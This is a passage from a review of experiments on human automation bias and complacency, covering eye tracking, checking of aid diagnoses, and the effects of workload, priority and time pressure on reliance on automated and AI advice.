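Laboratory scores may also be weak predictors of multitasking at work. In the study of officer cadets, military experience predicted performance in military multitasking better than laboratory measures did, including those from the MATB.

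### What a missed failure can show

A missed failure shows that a person didn't respond in time, but not why. Suppose a gauge stays out of range for ten seconds before returning to normal. One operator looks at it every 20 seconds and always reads it correctly, so they catch half the malfunctions. A second looks every ten seconds but misreads half the malfunctions because the markings are too small. A third also looks every ten seconds, but half the time is thinking about something else and doesn't take in the reading. All three have the same score, but only the first might be checking too little, and the second needs a better gauge.

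In the 1993 single-task experiment, people detected the malfunctions easily, so an unreadable display is unlikely to be the main reason people missed them when doing several tasks. The display could still have contributed, because a pointer that is easy to read at leisure may be hard to read in a quick glance between joystick movements.

Ordinary lapses of vigilance are harder to rule out as an explanation. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, and the decline after 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment looks similar. However, people on the alternating schedule had been working just as long and noticed more failures. Gouraud and colleagues propose that mind wandering, or thinking about things unrelated to the task, is closely linked to complacency. Estimates of how much time people spend this way range from 24% to 60%. In an experiment by Casner and Schooler, pilots'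 minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when the pilots did not need to interact with the system.

Mind wandering doesn't explain the 1993 experiment well. It is usually more common when work is easy and monotonous, so it should have caused the most misses when monitoring was the only task, but people did best in that condition. It may be a bigger problem in a cockpit where automation does most of the flying and the pilot has little to do.

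Scores on the other tasks can help separate these causes. Tracking should stay the same or improve if people miss failures because they are concentrating on the joystick, but get worse if their minds have wandered. Response times also help, because noticing a failure late is different from never noticing it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, which also uses simulated air traffic control, treats slow intervention and failure to intervene as separate outcomes. It measures changes in each person's mental state as well as differences between people, since a generally careful operator may still miss a conflict during a brief lapse.

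Reports from real flights provide much less evidence. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of a NASA database of aviation incidents, in which 77% of the cases where investigators suspected overreliance on automation also involved a probable vigilance failure. Incident reports rarely record how often the pilot had checked the instruments before the failure, so it is hard to tell from them whether the overreliance or the lapse in vigilance came first.

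## Experiments that record where operators look and what they check

Eye trackers record the direction of a person's gaze many times a second. They can show whether someone who missed a failure had been looking at the gauge, but not whether that person read it correctly or was thinking about something else.

Researchers usually divide the screen into one area per task and calculate dwell time, the percentage of time the eyes spend in each area. Less dwell time on the raw data while the aid is silent suggests more reliance on its silence. The delay between an alert and the first look at the data shows how seriously people take alerts, but it can't be measured when someone obeys an alert without looking at the data.

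Another method is to hide the data until the operator asks for it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had operators click on a tank, valve or graph to see its reading for ten seconds, while the computer logged every click. The researchers determined in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, then calculated the share of these that each person opened. This standard, of the kind Moray and Inagaki asked for, defines a complete check but doesn't show whether one was worth the time. Clicking also takes more effort than glancing, so people may check less than they would if the data were always visible.

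### A shared cause in attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives a shared explanation for complacency and automation bias. When several tasks compete for attention, people tend to withdraw it from the one that automation is handling. They therefore look at the raw data less when they should be watching for missed failures or checking advice. The strength of this effect depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

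Manzey and his colleagues add two feedback loops. Each time the aid is right, trust grows and checking seems less necessary. If people then check less and nothing goes wrong, the habit strengthens. An error by the aid has the opposite effect, and the researchers expected this effect to be stronger.

If this account is right, people will look at raw data less when an aid is monitoring it, and less still when their other work gets harder. They will check less and less while the aid keeps being right, and more again after it fails. Most people who follow wrong advice will not have looked at the data that contradicted it.

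Two studies by Bahner and colleagues in 2008, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, favoured the attentional account of automation bias over an older view that it is a bias in weighing evidence. Between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and those who did had generally not checked it properly. The older view implies that people see the contradicting data, understand it and side with the aid anyway.

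### Where drone pilots looked

Wickens and colleagues recorded eye movements in their study of simulated drone flight. The student pilots flew to a series of targets, inspected each one with a camera and answered a question about it, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, they searched an image window for small camouflaged targets and monitored gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

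One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. Of the two 60% reliable aids, the false-alarm-prone one gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone one gave one false alarm and missed three failures. In the table, "quiet" periods are when the pilots were only flying and searching, and "busy" periods are when they were also inspecting a target.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
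|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time on the search window, quiet | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Dwell time on the map, quiet | 36.7% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Dwell time on the gauges, quiet | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Dwell time on the message box, quiet | 4.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Camouflaged targets found, quiet | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures detected, quiet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
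| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time to failures, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before the first look at the gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The dwell times in each column add up to between 104% and 111%, so small differences between them mean little. Judging from the reported statistics, each comparison of gaze between two groups also used only about 15 pilots. Two differences are still clear. The perfect aid more than halved the time pilots spent looking at the gauges, and false alarms greatly delayed their first look after an alert.

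That delay is the most direct form of the cry-wolf effect. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, almost as long as pilots with no alert, and then seem to have spent more time checking before they responded. Wickens and colleagues estimate this extra time at about 7.5 seconds, by comparing the delays in looking with the delays in responding. The estimate is rough because the two sets of times can't describe exactly the same failures. If they did, the unaided pilots would have responded, on average, more than seven seconds before they looked.

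The miss-prone aid drew attention to the gauges, as Meyer's distinction predicts, and pilots who had it found the fewest camouflaged targets. Wickens and colleagues presume that they found fewer because their gaze shifted. However, the perfect aid gave pilots more time for the search window than they had without an aid, but they found no more targets. A drop in dwell time from 50% to 45.5% therefore seems too small to explain a drop from 89% to 61% in targets found. Worrying about the gauges might have taken mental effort that doesn't show up in gaze, or the difference might be partly chance, since the overall effect on target search was only marginal (p = 0.10).

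Pilots with this aid looked at the gauges more than unaided pilots did, yet detected fewer failures. The extra looking was in quiet periods, when every group caught every failure. The aided pilots missed failures only in busy periods, for which the study reports no dwell times. Perhaps they watched the gauges when they had time and waited for an alert when they didn't.

The gaze data also suggest that pilots distrusted the silence of an aid prone to false alarms. When the aids were silent, pilots with this aid looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, although their aid announced nearly every failure. But it did miss one, so a few extra looks were justified, and pilots spent almost as much time on the search window as they would have with a perfect aid.

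### What operators open before accepting a diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues studied checking in a more complicated task. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which could develop nine different faults. When an alarm went off, they had to identify the fault, order the right repair from a menu and control the system by hand for the minute the repair took. If they ordered the wrong repair, they had to keep doing so until they found the right one. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

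One group had no aid. The other three had scripted aids that differed in degree of automation, or how much of the work the aid took over. The simplest gave a diagnosis. The next also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried them out once the operator confirmed the diagnosis.

Participants all worked by hand for the first 40-minute block, used their aid for the next three blocks and then went back to manual work. The aids were right about the first 18 faults and wrong about the last one before they were withdrawn. The aids had also been right throughout training, but the experimenters had told participants that the aids were not perfect and warned them to check each diagnosis.

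| | No aid | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the correct repair | – | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time that oxygen was out of range | – | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Wrong answers on the fault that the aids misdiagnosed | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Judging by the click logs, participants were careful. While the aids were right, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed for a complete check, and this share did not fall over the three blocks, although they did open fewer readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as learning to check efficiently, which seems right because it saved effort without weakening the check.

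People skipped more steps when a check was harder. They completed 97.6% of the steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and see how it reacted. Most of these omissions came from the group whose aid was the most automated, who tended to open the readings but leave out the adjustments. This group never had to make such adjustments after confirming a diagnosis, and may have carried the habit of not making them over to checking.

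This group also confirmed diagnoses faster, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Lorenz and colleagues found that people with the most automated aid spent more time checking. But that aid acted after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it, so confirming quickly saved no time. The amount of checking may therefore depend less on how much the aid does than on whether checking delays the repair.

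Despite all this checking, 18 of the 42 people with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 unaided people misdiagnosed the same fault. The degree of automation made no detectable difference, but with groups of 14, the experiment could have detected only a very large one.

The aids still prevented more errors than they caused. Unaided participants misdiagnosed about 9% of the other 18 faults, or 1.6 per person, while aided participants misdiagnosed almost none. The aid's wrong diagnosis added only about 0.36 errors per person. An aid that erred more often, or erred on the most dangerous faults, could easily do more harm than good.

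When the aids were withdrawn, participants diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Checking the aid's diagnoses had probably given them practice in making their own. The two groups who had kept making repairs by hand also got better at keeping the oxygen level in range, but the group whose aid made repairs automatically got slightly worse. The effect was weak after two hours of aided work, and Manzey and colleagues point out that loss of skill in real jobs develops over months or years.

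### Looking without taking in

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened all the readings needed to tell that the aid was wrong. People who followed the wrong diagnosis and people who rejected it did not differ reliably in the share of necessary readings they opened.

People who rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the second group looked at the readings without taking them in. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in front of them because their attention is elsewhere. The first group's extra time doesn't show that looking longer helped them spot the error, since they may have looked longer because they had already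 noticed that something was wrong.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 88 other engineering students and only the most automated aid, to test what people had taken in. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had checked and what those readings had shown. Eleven participants accepted the wrong diagnosis.

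| What the 11 people had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Skipped part of the check | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what it showed | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, reported it correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

Over the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the data that contradicted it. If attention means only where people look or what they open, a purely attentional account therefore fails in more than half of the cases. Manzey and colleagues still treat attention as the main explanation, but they define it to include the mental processing of what people see. They also allow that people occasionally discount the evidence knowingly. This account fits the results better but is harder to test, because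 click logs and eye trackers cannot record mental processing.

Recall is an imperfect substitute for recording what people look at. Three of the four people who misreported the data said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. They might have paid no attention to the reading and later reported what the aid had led them to expect. Or they might have read the display but misinterpreted it because of that expectation. Asking about another reading, one for which the diagnosis created no expectation, would help separate these explanations, since an inattentive person should do badly on that too.

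In the second experiment, only one person clearly saw that the readings contradicted the aid and still sided with it. That may be because the readings unambiguously ruled out the wrong diagnosis. When the evidence is uncertain, as in the dot-sorting experiments, people have to weigh it against the aid's verdict, and they probably make more mistakes in doing so.

Operators can look at information without taking it in during other tasks too. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator showing the automation's mode and still got the mode wrong.

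### What an earlier failure changes

The second experiment also tested the feedback loops. Half of the participants saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session, and the other half saw none until the end. Within each half, some got five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others got 20.

Only two of the 44 people who had seen the aid make an early mistake followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. In the longer sessions, people who had seen a mistake also opened more of the necessary readings, 97.4% compared with 92.0%. Their trust fell sharply after the mistake and slowly recovered as the aid kept being right, but they still checked almost all the necessary readings throughout.

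There was less evidence for the other loop. People trusted the aid more as it kept being right, but they opened about as many of the necessary readings at the end as at the beginning. They were also no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones (5 of 44) than after five (6 of 44). A few hours may be too short for carelessness to build up, or most of it may have developed during training, when the aid was always right.

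These results qualify the 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In the first experiment, 43% of aided participants followed the wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning to check. In the second, seeing the aid fail greatly reduced such errors, which gives trainers a reason to let people experience failures.

### Trust and gaze under load

In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) had participants steer with a joystick while monitoring gauges with help from a signalling system that was 70% reliable. When steering was harder, participants looked at the gauges less and also reported less trust in the system, so looking at an automated task less does not necessarily mean trusting the automation more.

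The drop in looking fits the 2010 account, but trust also dropped, so greater trust can't be the reason people looked less. In one experiment, a mediation analysis suggested that reduced trust accounted for part of the effect of load on looking, but a second experiment did not replicate this. Looking less could also have lowered trust, because people who rarely see the system at work have less evidence that it works well.

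Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, suspected that people looked less because they were giving priority to the harder steering task. They gave 40 participants steering targets based on their practice scores. One group had to steer better than in practice, while the other could steer worse and so give more attention to the gauges and a fuel task. Harder steering reduced trust in the aid's performance only in the group that could steer worse, although the researchers had expected it to reduce trust mainly in the other group. People who had to put steering first may have blamed their instructions, not the aid, for poor monitoring.

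The dwell times in this experiment reflect more than checking, because the alert was a silent red light just above the gauges and people had to look at that part of the screen to see it. The aid gave 12 false alarms in each 20-minute block but never missed a malfunction, so someone who noticed every red light had no need to look at the gauges the rest of the time. Looking less would be overreliance only if it made people miss alerts or accept false ones.

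In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (2026), Yamani, Jackson and colleagues reanalysed the same data to see how predictably people moved their eyes between displays. The usual measure is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of eye movements that start from display i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that such a movement goes to display j. With three displays, someone who always looks at them in the same order has an entropy of 0, and someone who is equally likely to go to either of the other two has an entropy of 1 bit. People who rated the aid's performance as more trustworthy moved their eyes less predictably. This is a correlation in data from the earlier experiment, so it adds no independent evidence, and entropy doesn't measure how much people checked the aid.

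A study of driving automation, which is not a diagnostic aid, also suggests that gaze is not a simple sign of trust. In the experiment reported in *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people used a simulated car that sometimes drove itself. Those who trusted it more looked longer and more often at displays inside the car, especially a tablet. They may have been supervising the automation more closely or paying less attention to the road.

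People may also fail to check the least reliable automation most closely. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected fewer automation failures under high workload, and overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. They divided their gaze fairly evenly among the displays and detected a similar share of failures on each. The study concludes that people form a single level of trust in the whole system, which fits Jackson's finding that one unreliable drone lowered trust in another. Participants might also have looked at the displays evenly because they hadn't learned which was worst, or because it was easier to scan all three in a regular pattern.

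When operators look at every display equally often, most of the failures they miss can still be on the least reliable one. If each display handled 100 events and operators caught 60% of the automation's errors on each, they would miss 12 errors on the least reliable display, six on the next and two on the most reliable.

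## Experiments that vary workload, priority or time pressure

People tend to look less at the task an aid is handling when their other work gets harder. This doesn't necessarily mean they defer to the aid more, because an operator who skips a check may either follow an alert or ignore it. Researchers also use "workload" to describe several different changes to an experiment, and these changes give people different reasons to skip a check.

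In the machine example, a five-second glance after an alert saved nearly 8 points and lost 5, so it was worth making. Any one of the following four changes would reverse that.

| Change | Effect on the glance after an alert |
|---|---|
| A second task: extra work raises the value of time from 1 point a second to 2 | It still saves nearly 8 points but now costs 10 |
| A harder main task: the operator's d′ falls from 1 to 0.5 | It saves about 4 points and costs 5 |
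| Less time: the verdict is due in three seconds | The operator can't finish it |
| A new priority: a wrong verdict loses 20 points instead of 40 | It saves about 4 points and costs 5 |

The best operator stops glancing in all four cases, but how much the operator should trust the aid depends on what changed. A second task or a new priority doesn't reduce the operator's ability to judge a machine. A harder main task or a deadline that cuts the inspection short makes the operator's own verdict less accurate, which is a good reason to give the aid more weight.

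### A second or third task

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how people respond to alarms when they can't check them, when they can, and when they have more work to do. Across four experiments, 256 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They used mental arithmetic to order chemicals while about six containers of finished product a minute passed a quality control station. A scripted aid showed a red light for a faulty container and a green light for a sound one, and participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

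The aid raised an alarm for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the sound ones. The experimenters varied the proportion of faulty containers across five groups so that the alarms' positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. After participants had practised on 100 containers, the experimenters told them exactly how often each light was right and wrong.

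In the first experiment, the lights were the only information participants had. Of the 21 people whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 obeyed almost all of them. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 obeyed some and ignored others, and three obeyed them all.

Participants earned 2 points for a right decision about a container, lost 2 for a wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each correct order. With a PPV of 50%, obeying and ignoring the alarms earned the same on average, so ignoring them was better because it left more time for orders. With a PPV of 30%, obeying an alarm earned on average 1.6 points less than ignoring it, a bigger loss than a correct order could make up. Yet the five people in that group who used a mixed strategy obeyed 47% of their alarms. This excess compliance can't have come from failing to check,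 because there was nothing to check. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these people were reluctant to ignore alarms outright.

Whether reliance is excessive also depends on the value of the other work. In the group with a PPV of 90%, about 82% of the containers were faulty, so a green light was right only 41% of the time. Letting a green-lit container through was still reasonable for anyone who could complete an order in less than about twice the time that the rework clicks took. Sending it for rework would have gained only about 0.7 points on average, roughly half the value of an order. Only two people in this group sent nearly every green-lit container for rework.

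In the second experiment, participants could check each light against other data, but this took time away from ordering. The cry-wolf effect became much smaller, so participants in the first experiment probably ignored many of the alarms because they had no better way to respond. Making the check more laborious in the third experiment did not change this result, but adding a third task in the fourth experiment did. Participants had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order, which took at least 40 seconds each time.

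The researchers had expected both changes to reduce checking. They also expected people who checked less to obey more alarms when most were right and ignore more when most were false. If they are right, extra work can raise compliance with one aid and lower it with another, so an experiment with only one aid can't show how extra work affects compliance in general. The contrast between the third and fourth experiments suggests that competing work affects people more than the effort of checking, but the comparison is fair only if the two changes added similar demands.

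McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) found that a higher workload affected younger adults' performance and their compliance with an aid, while older adults showed no change. The older adults may have coped better with the added load, or the lower workload may have already used up all the attention they could spare.

### A change in priority

Experimenters can also keep the tasks the same and change which one people are told to prioritize. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and colleagues had participants operate a simulated drone, searching for military targets while doing another task. An aid searched for the targets in parallel. The researchers told participants to prioritize one task or the other, and also varied the aid's threshold so that its errors were mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

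Task priority made more difference with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one. This fits the distinction between compliance and reliance, which partly accounted for the effects of the threshold under both priorities. People whose aid often misses targets must decide how much to search when it gives no alert, and the priority instructions apply directly to that decision. With a false-alarm-prone aid, the alerts largely determine when people look.

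Directing more attention to the false-alarm-prone aid made the person and the aid perform worse together. This suggests that paying more attention to an aid does not always help operators use it better. They may check its alerts against the evidence, but they may also give more weight to alerts that are mostly wrong, or drop other work each time one sounds.

In Sato and colleagues' steering experiment, the effect of load also depended on which task had priority. When researchers make one task harder without telling participants which task comes first, participants have to set the priority themselves and may do so differently.

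### A harder main task

The drone aid improved performance even though it was only 60% reliable, well below the 70% break-even point in Wickens and Dixon's synthesis. This was probably because the researchers had made the targets very hard to detect.

In the contingent criterion model, a weak aid can help on a hard task. When signals appear on half the trials, an aid that is right 60% of the time can add only about half a percentage point for someone who is right 84% of the time alone. It can add 3 points for someone who is right only 60% of the time, because the aid's evidence is as good as their own. The break-even point is therefore probably lower when people find the task harder.

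Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, varied the difficulty of a task that people did with a real AI image classifier. The 34 participants identified objects in noisy photographs, choosing among four answers. They had six seconds to give a first answer, then saw the classifier's answer and gave a final one. The researchers chose 240 photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly 80% at each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard). In half of the experiment, a heatmap showed which part of the photograph had most influenced the classifier.

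The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) to estimate how hard people were working during their first look. They divided the strength of a brain rhythm that tends to grow with mental effort by the strength of one that tends to shrink, then had an algorithm use this ratio to sort each person's trials into low and high workload. The results matched the labels on 79% of the photographs labeled "easy" or "hard". Some mismatch is reasonable, because a photograph that puzzles one person may be obvious to another.

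The researchers measured overreliance by counting how often people kept a correct first answer when the model gave a wrong one. The odds of keeping it were about a tenth as high under high workload as under low workload. Someone who kept it 90% of the time under low workload would keep it only about 48% of the time under high workload. However, people under high workload were no more likely to accept the model's answer when they had been wrong and it was right. The heatmaps made no detectable difference to either measure.

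Part of the increase in overreliance comes from how Zhang and colleagues counted it. They included trials where people switched from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't reduce accuracy, but left out trials where people kept a wrong first answer after different wrong advice. People's first answers are wrong more often on hard photographs, so their score falls even if their willingness to switch stays the same. For example, suppose people switch in 20% of disagreements and their wrong answers always differ from the model's. If the share of correct first answers falls from 90% to 50%, the score falls from 78% to 67%. That drop is much smaller than the observed one, so the counting rule probably explains only some of it.

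People also had good reason to defer more on the hard photographs, where the model was still right about 80% of the time and they were much less accurate. Even so, they would have done better on these photographs by always accepting the model's answer. They therefore accepted more bad advice and still deferred too little overall, as in the dot-sorting example. On easy photographs, where people alone were about as accurate as the model, people using the model were more accurate than either alone.

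This agrees with *Leaving money on the table*, in which people didn't increase their dependence enough when their own task became harder. On hard decisions, the main problem seems to be choosing which advice to accept. A person with only a vague idea of what a photograph shows has little basis for telling the model's good answers from its bad ones.

### More dependence under time pressure

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid of high or low reliability. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

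Time pressure can improve performance with a good aid because people with plenty of time usually give the aid too little weight. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes this pattern in an earlier study by Rice and Keller. With enough time, people tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and matched or beat the aid. A deadline can therefore correct disuse by giving people less opportunity to overrule good advice. But it doesn't help them recognise bad advice, so the same deadline is harmful with a poor aid.

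People can use an aid more often without handing over the decision to it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people who used planning software, which is not a diagnostic aid, to match missiles to missions. When the time requirements changed towards the end of the mission, people used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem.

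### Less searching under time pressure

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, examined how much of each simulated medical image people searched. People searched less under time pressure and when they had an aid. Time pressure made unaided people less accurate, but a highly reliable aid prevented this loss. People with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

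The results of this study and the one by Rice and colleagues are consistent. One found more dependence on the aid under time pressure, and the other found less searching, which is usually a sign of more dependence. Less searching is weaker evidence, though, because people with less time search less whether or not they have an aid. To show that time pressure increases deference, the reduction in searching has to be larger with the aid than without it.

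The studies differ more clearly on whether time pressure can improve performance. In the drone experiments, people with a good aid performed better under time pressure. With medical images, the aid only kept performance from falling. The aid does not seem to have prevented a drop in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, where accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure, mostly because people missed more targets. People were also slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

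The effort of checking may explain some of this. To check an aid's result that an X-ray shows no target, a person has to search the whole image, just as they would without the aid. When a deadline cuts that search short, they have less evidence of their own and less basis for checking the aid. If the aid is good, they then lose little accuracy by following it and more by trusting what they saw in a hurried search.

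The effect of a deadline also depends on how tight it is. Someone who needs five seconds to inspect an image has little reason to behave differently when the limit drops from 20 seconds to 10, but a strong reason to when it drops to two. We therefore can't compare "high" and "low" time pressure across studies unless we know how long people take without a deadline.

### Two, five or ten seconds to compare faces

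In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. People typically take five or six seconds to decide this without a deadline. The participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again.

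The researchers based the system on a real neural network that had classified every pair correctly. They reversed its output for six of the 78 pairs, choosing ones where that output had been borderline. This made the system 92.3% accurate, and they told participants this figure. The first row of the table follows from the averages they report.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
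| Correct before the advice | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Correct after the advice | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Trials on which people changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy after wrong advice | 44% | 45% | 31% |

People gained most from the advice when they had only two seconds to look, and they also changed their answers more often. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the system, but point out that people also had more wrong answers to change. By a rough calculation, assuming people were about as accurate on the six reversed pairs as on the rest, they changed their answers in about 45% of disagreements with the system after two seconds of viewing and 42% after ten. More than half of the rise in changed answers would then come from the larger number of disagreements rather than a greater willingness to defer.

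Even with two seconds, people deferred far too little. They would have been 92.3% accurate if they had followed every verdict the system gave. Across the three conditions, when they were wrong and the system was right, they accepted only about half of its corrections. They were most willing to change answers they had called guesses, which is a sensible way to use advice, but they also kept many weak answers.

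Hurried people may also have accepted more of the system's errors (last row of the table), but the difference was not statistically significant. There were only two such errors in each condition, so the effect could still be sizeable. An earlier version with easier faces also showed the predicted pattern, but the result was not significant, probably because people were already so accurate that the system had little room to help.

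This kind of deadline also prevents a second look. People could take as long as they liked to answer, but the photographs were gone when the advice appeared, so they could only compare the advice with their memory of the faces. A passport officer who disagrees with the system can usually look again, so the same time pressure might lead officers to check the faces more often and change their answers from memory less often.

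### Asking a chatbot with 30 seconds to answer

People using a chatbot may first have to decide whether to ask it for advice. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, describes three such experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School. Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's judgment as one's own without scrutiny. Participants worked on logic puzzles designed to suggest an obvious but wrong answer. The experimenters made the chatbot give right answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others.

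In the first experiment, people working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. With access to the chatbot, they solved 71% of the puzzles it got right and 31% of those it got wrong. They consulted it on more than half of the trials, and followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. By these figures, access to the chatbot improved overall accuracy if it was right on more than about three in eight puzzles.

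The second experiment gave all 485 participants access to the chatbot and limited half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit generally reduced accuracy, and people still relied heavily on the chatbot. This shows that reliance continues under time pressure, but not that time pressure increases it. The 30 seconds also included time spent using the chatbot. Writing a question and reading the reply might take most of that time, so the limit made it harder to get advice as well as to think independently. In the face-matching experiment, getting the advice took no time.

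In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants got a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether their answers were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among those who got neither. This suggests that people can scrutinise advice more when they have a reason to, since the bonus raises the value of accuracy much as an instruction to prioritise it would. But the same participants got both the bonus and the feedback, so either could have caused the difference.

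Participants had no second task while working on the chatbot puzzles or Zhang and colleagues' photographs. These experiments therefore show how people use AI advice when a decision is hard or hurried, but not how they use it while tracking a moving target or watching other displays.

### Whether load matters more than multitasking

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises two earlier reviews of which kinds of demand increase automation bias. Goddard and colleagues (2012) listed workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that increase reliance on automation. Lyell and Coiera (2017) concluded that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it is tied more closely to cognitive load than to multitasking. They considered it especially likely when the automation's output is complicated to verify.

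This does not necessarily conflict with the 1993 experiment, in which people with nothing else to do noticed failures easily. Checking a gauge takes a glance, whereas checking a recommendation may require a person to gather and combine many pieces of evidence, so a single task can be as much work as several simple ones. If so, adding a second task is just one way to make checking harder, and it should have little effect when the main task is easy enough for people to manage both.

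The third and fourth alarm experiments fit Lyell and Coiera's account less well, because an extra task made a difference but a harder check did not. Even the harder check may have been fairly easy. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's life-support experiment supports the account better, since people skipped more of the steps needed to verify a diagnosis when the check was more complicated.

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 studies of automation bias in work with AI, with 19,774 participants in total. They identify factors besides load and trust, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how much verification a task demands. They also conclude that explaining an AI system's output often fails to reduce the bias, which agrees with the heatmap result.

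The review is less informative about multitasking because its search terms covered automation bias and AI assistance but not workload, time pressure or second tasks. It also left out preprints and conference papers, and it treats complacency and automation bias as the same thing. Missing a gauge failure and accepting a wrong diagnosis could therefore both count as evidence about workload, even though they may have different causes.

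In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system for submarines that would estimate the crew's workload from data such as depth, manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels. When the crew is busy, it would hold back low-value cyber security alerts and let an AI system deal with more of them. They present the link between these conditions and the quality of human review as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet. They also warn that handing more alerts to the AI could teach the crew to approve its decisions without thinking, so they propose that people regularly review a sample of the alerts whatever the system recommends.

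## Simulated clinical, flight and control-room work

Most participants so far had only just learned their tasks. People trained for a job might know better when to doubt an aid, or they might have learned to trust it. The following experiments use more realistic work, although only some participants were qualified to do it, and only the control-room studies added a continuous second task.

| Simulated work | Participants | Aid | Demands besides the aided task |
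|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fire | Pilots | Automated checklist with wrong advice | The emergency itself; no separate second task reported |
| Prescribing | 120 medical students | Scripted drug alerts | One interruption in some scenarios |
| Reading mammograms | 27 radiologists | Suggestions presented as coming from an AI system | None reported |
| Estimating tumour cells | 28 pathology experts | A working AI model | A ten-second countdown on half of the images |
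| Reactor emergency | 45 and 31 students | Scripted automation, about 90% reliable | Watching 12 gauges throughout |

### Shutting down the wrong engine

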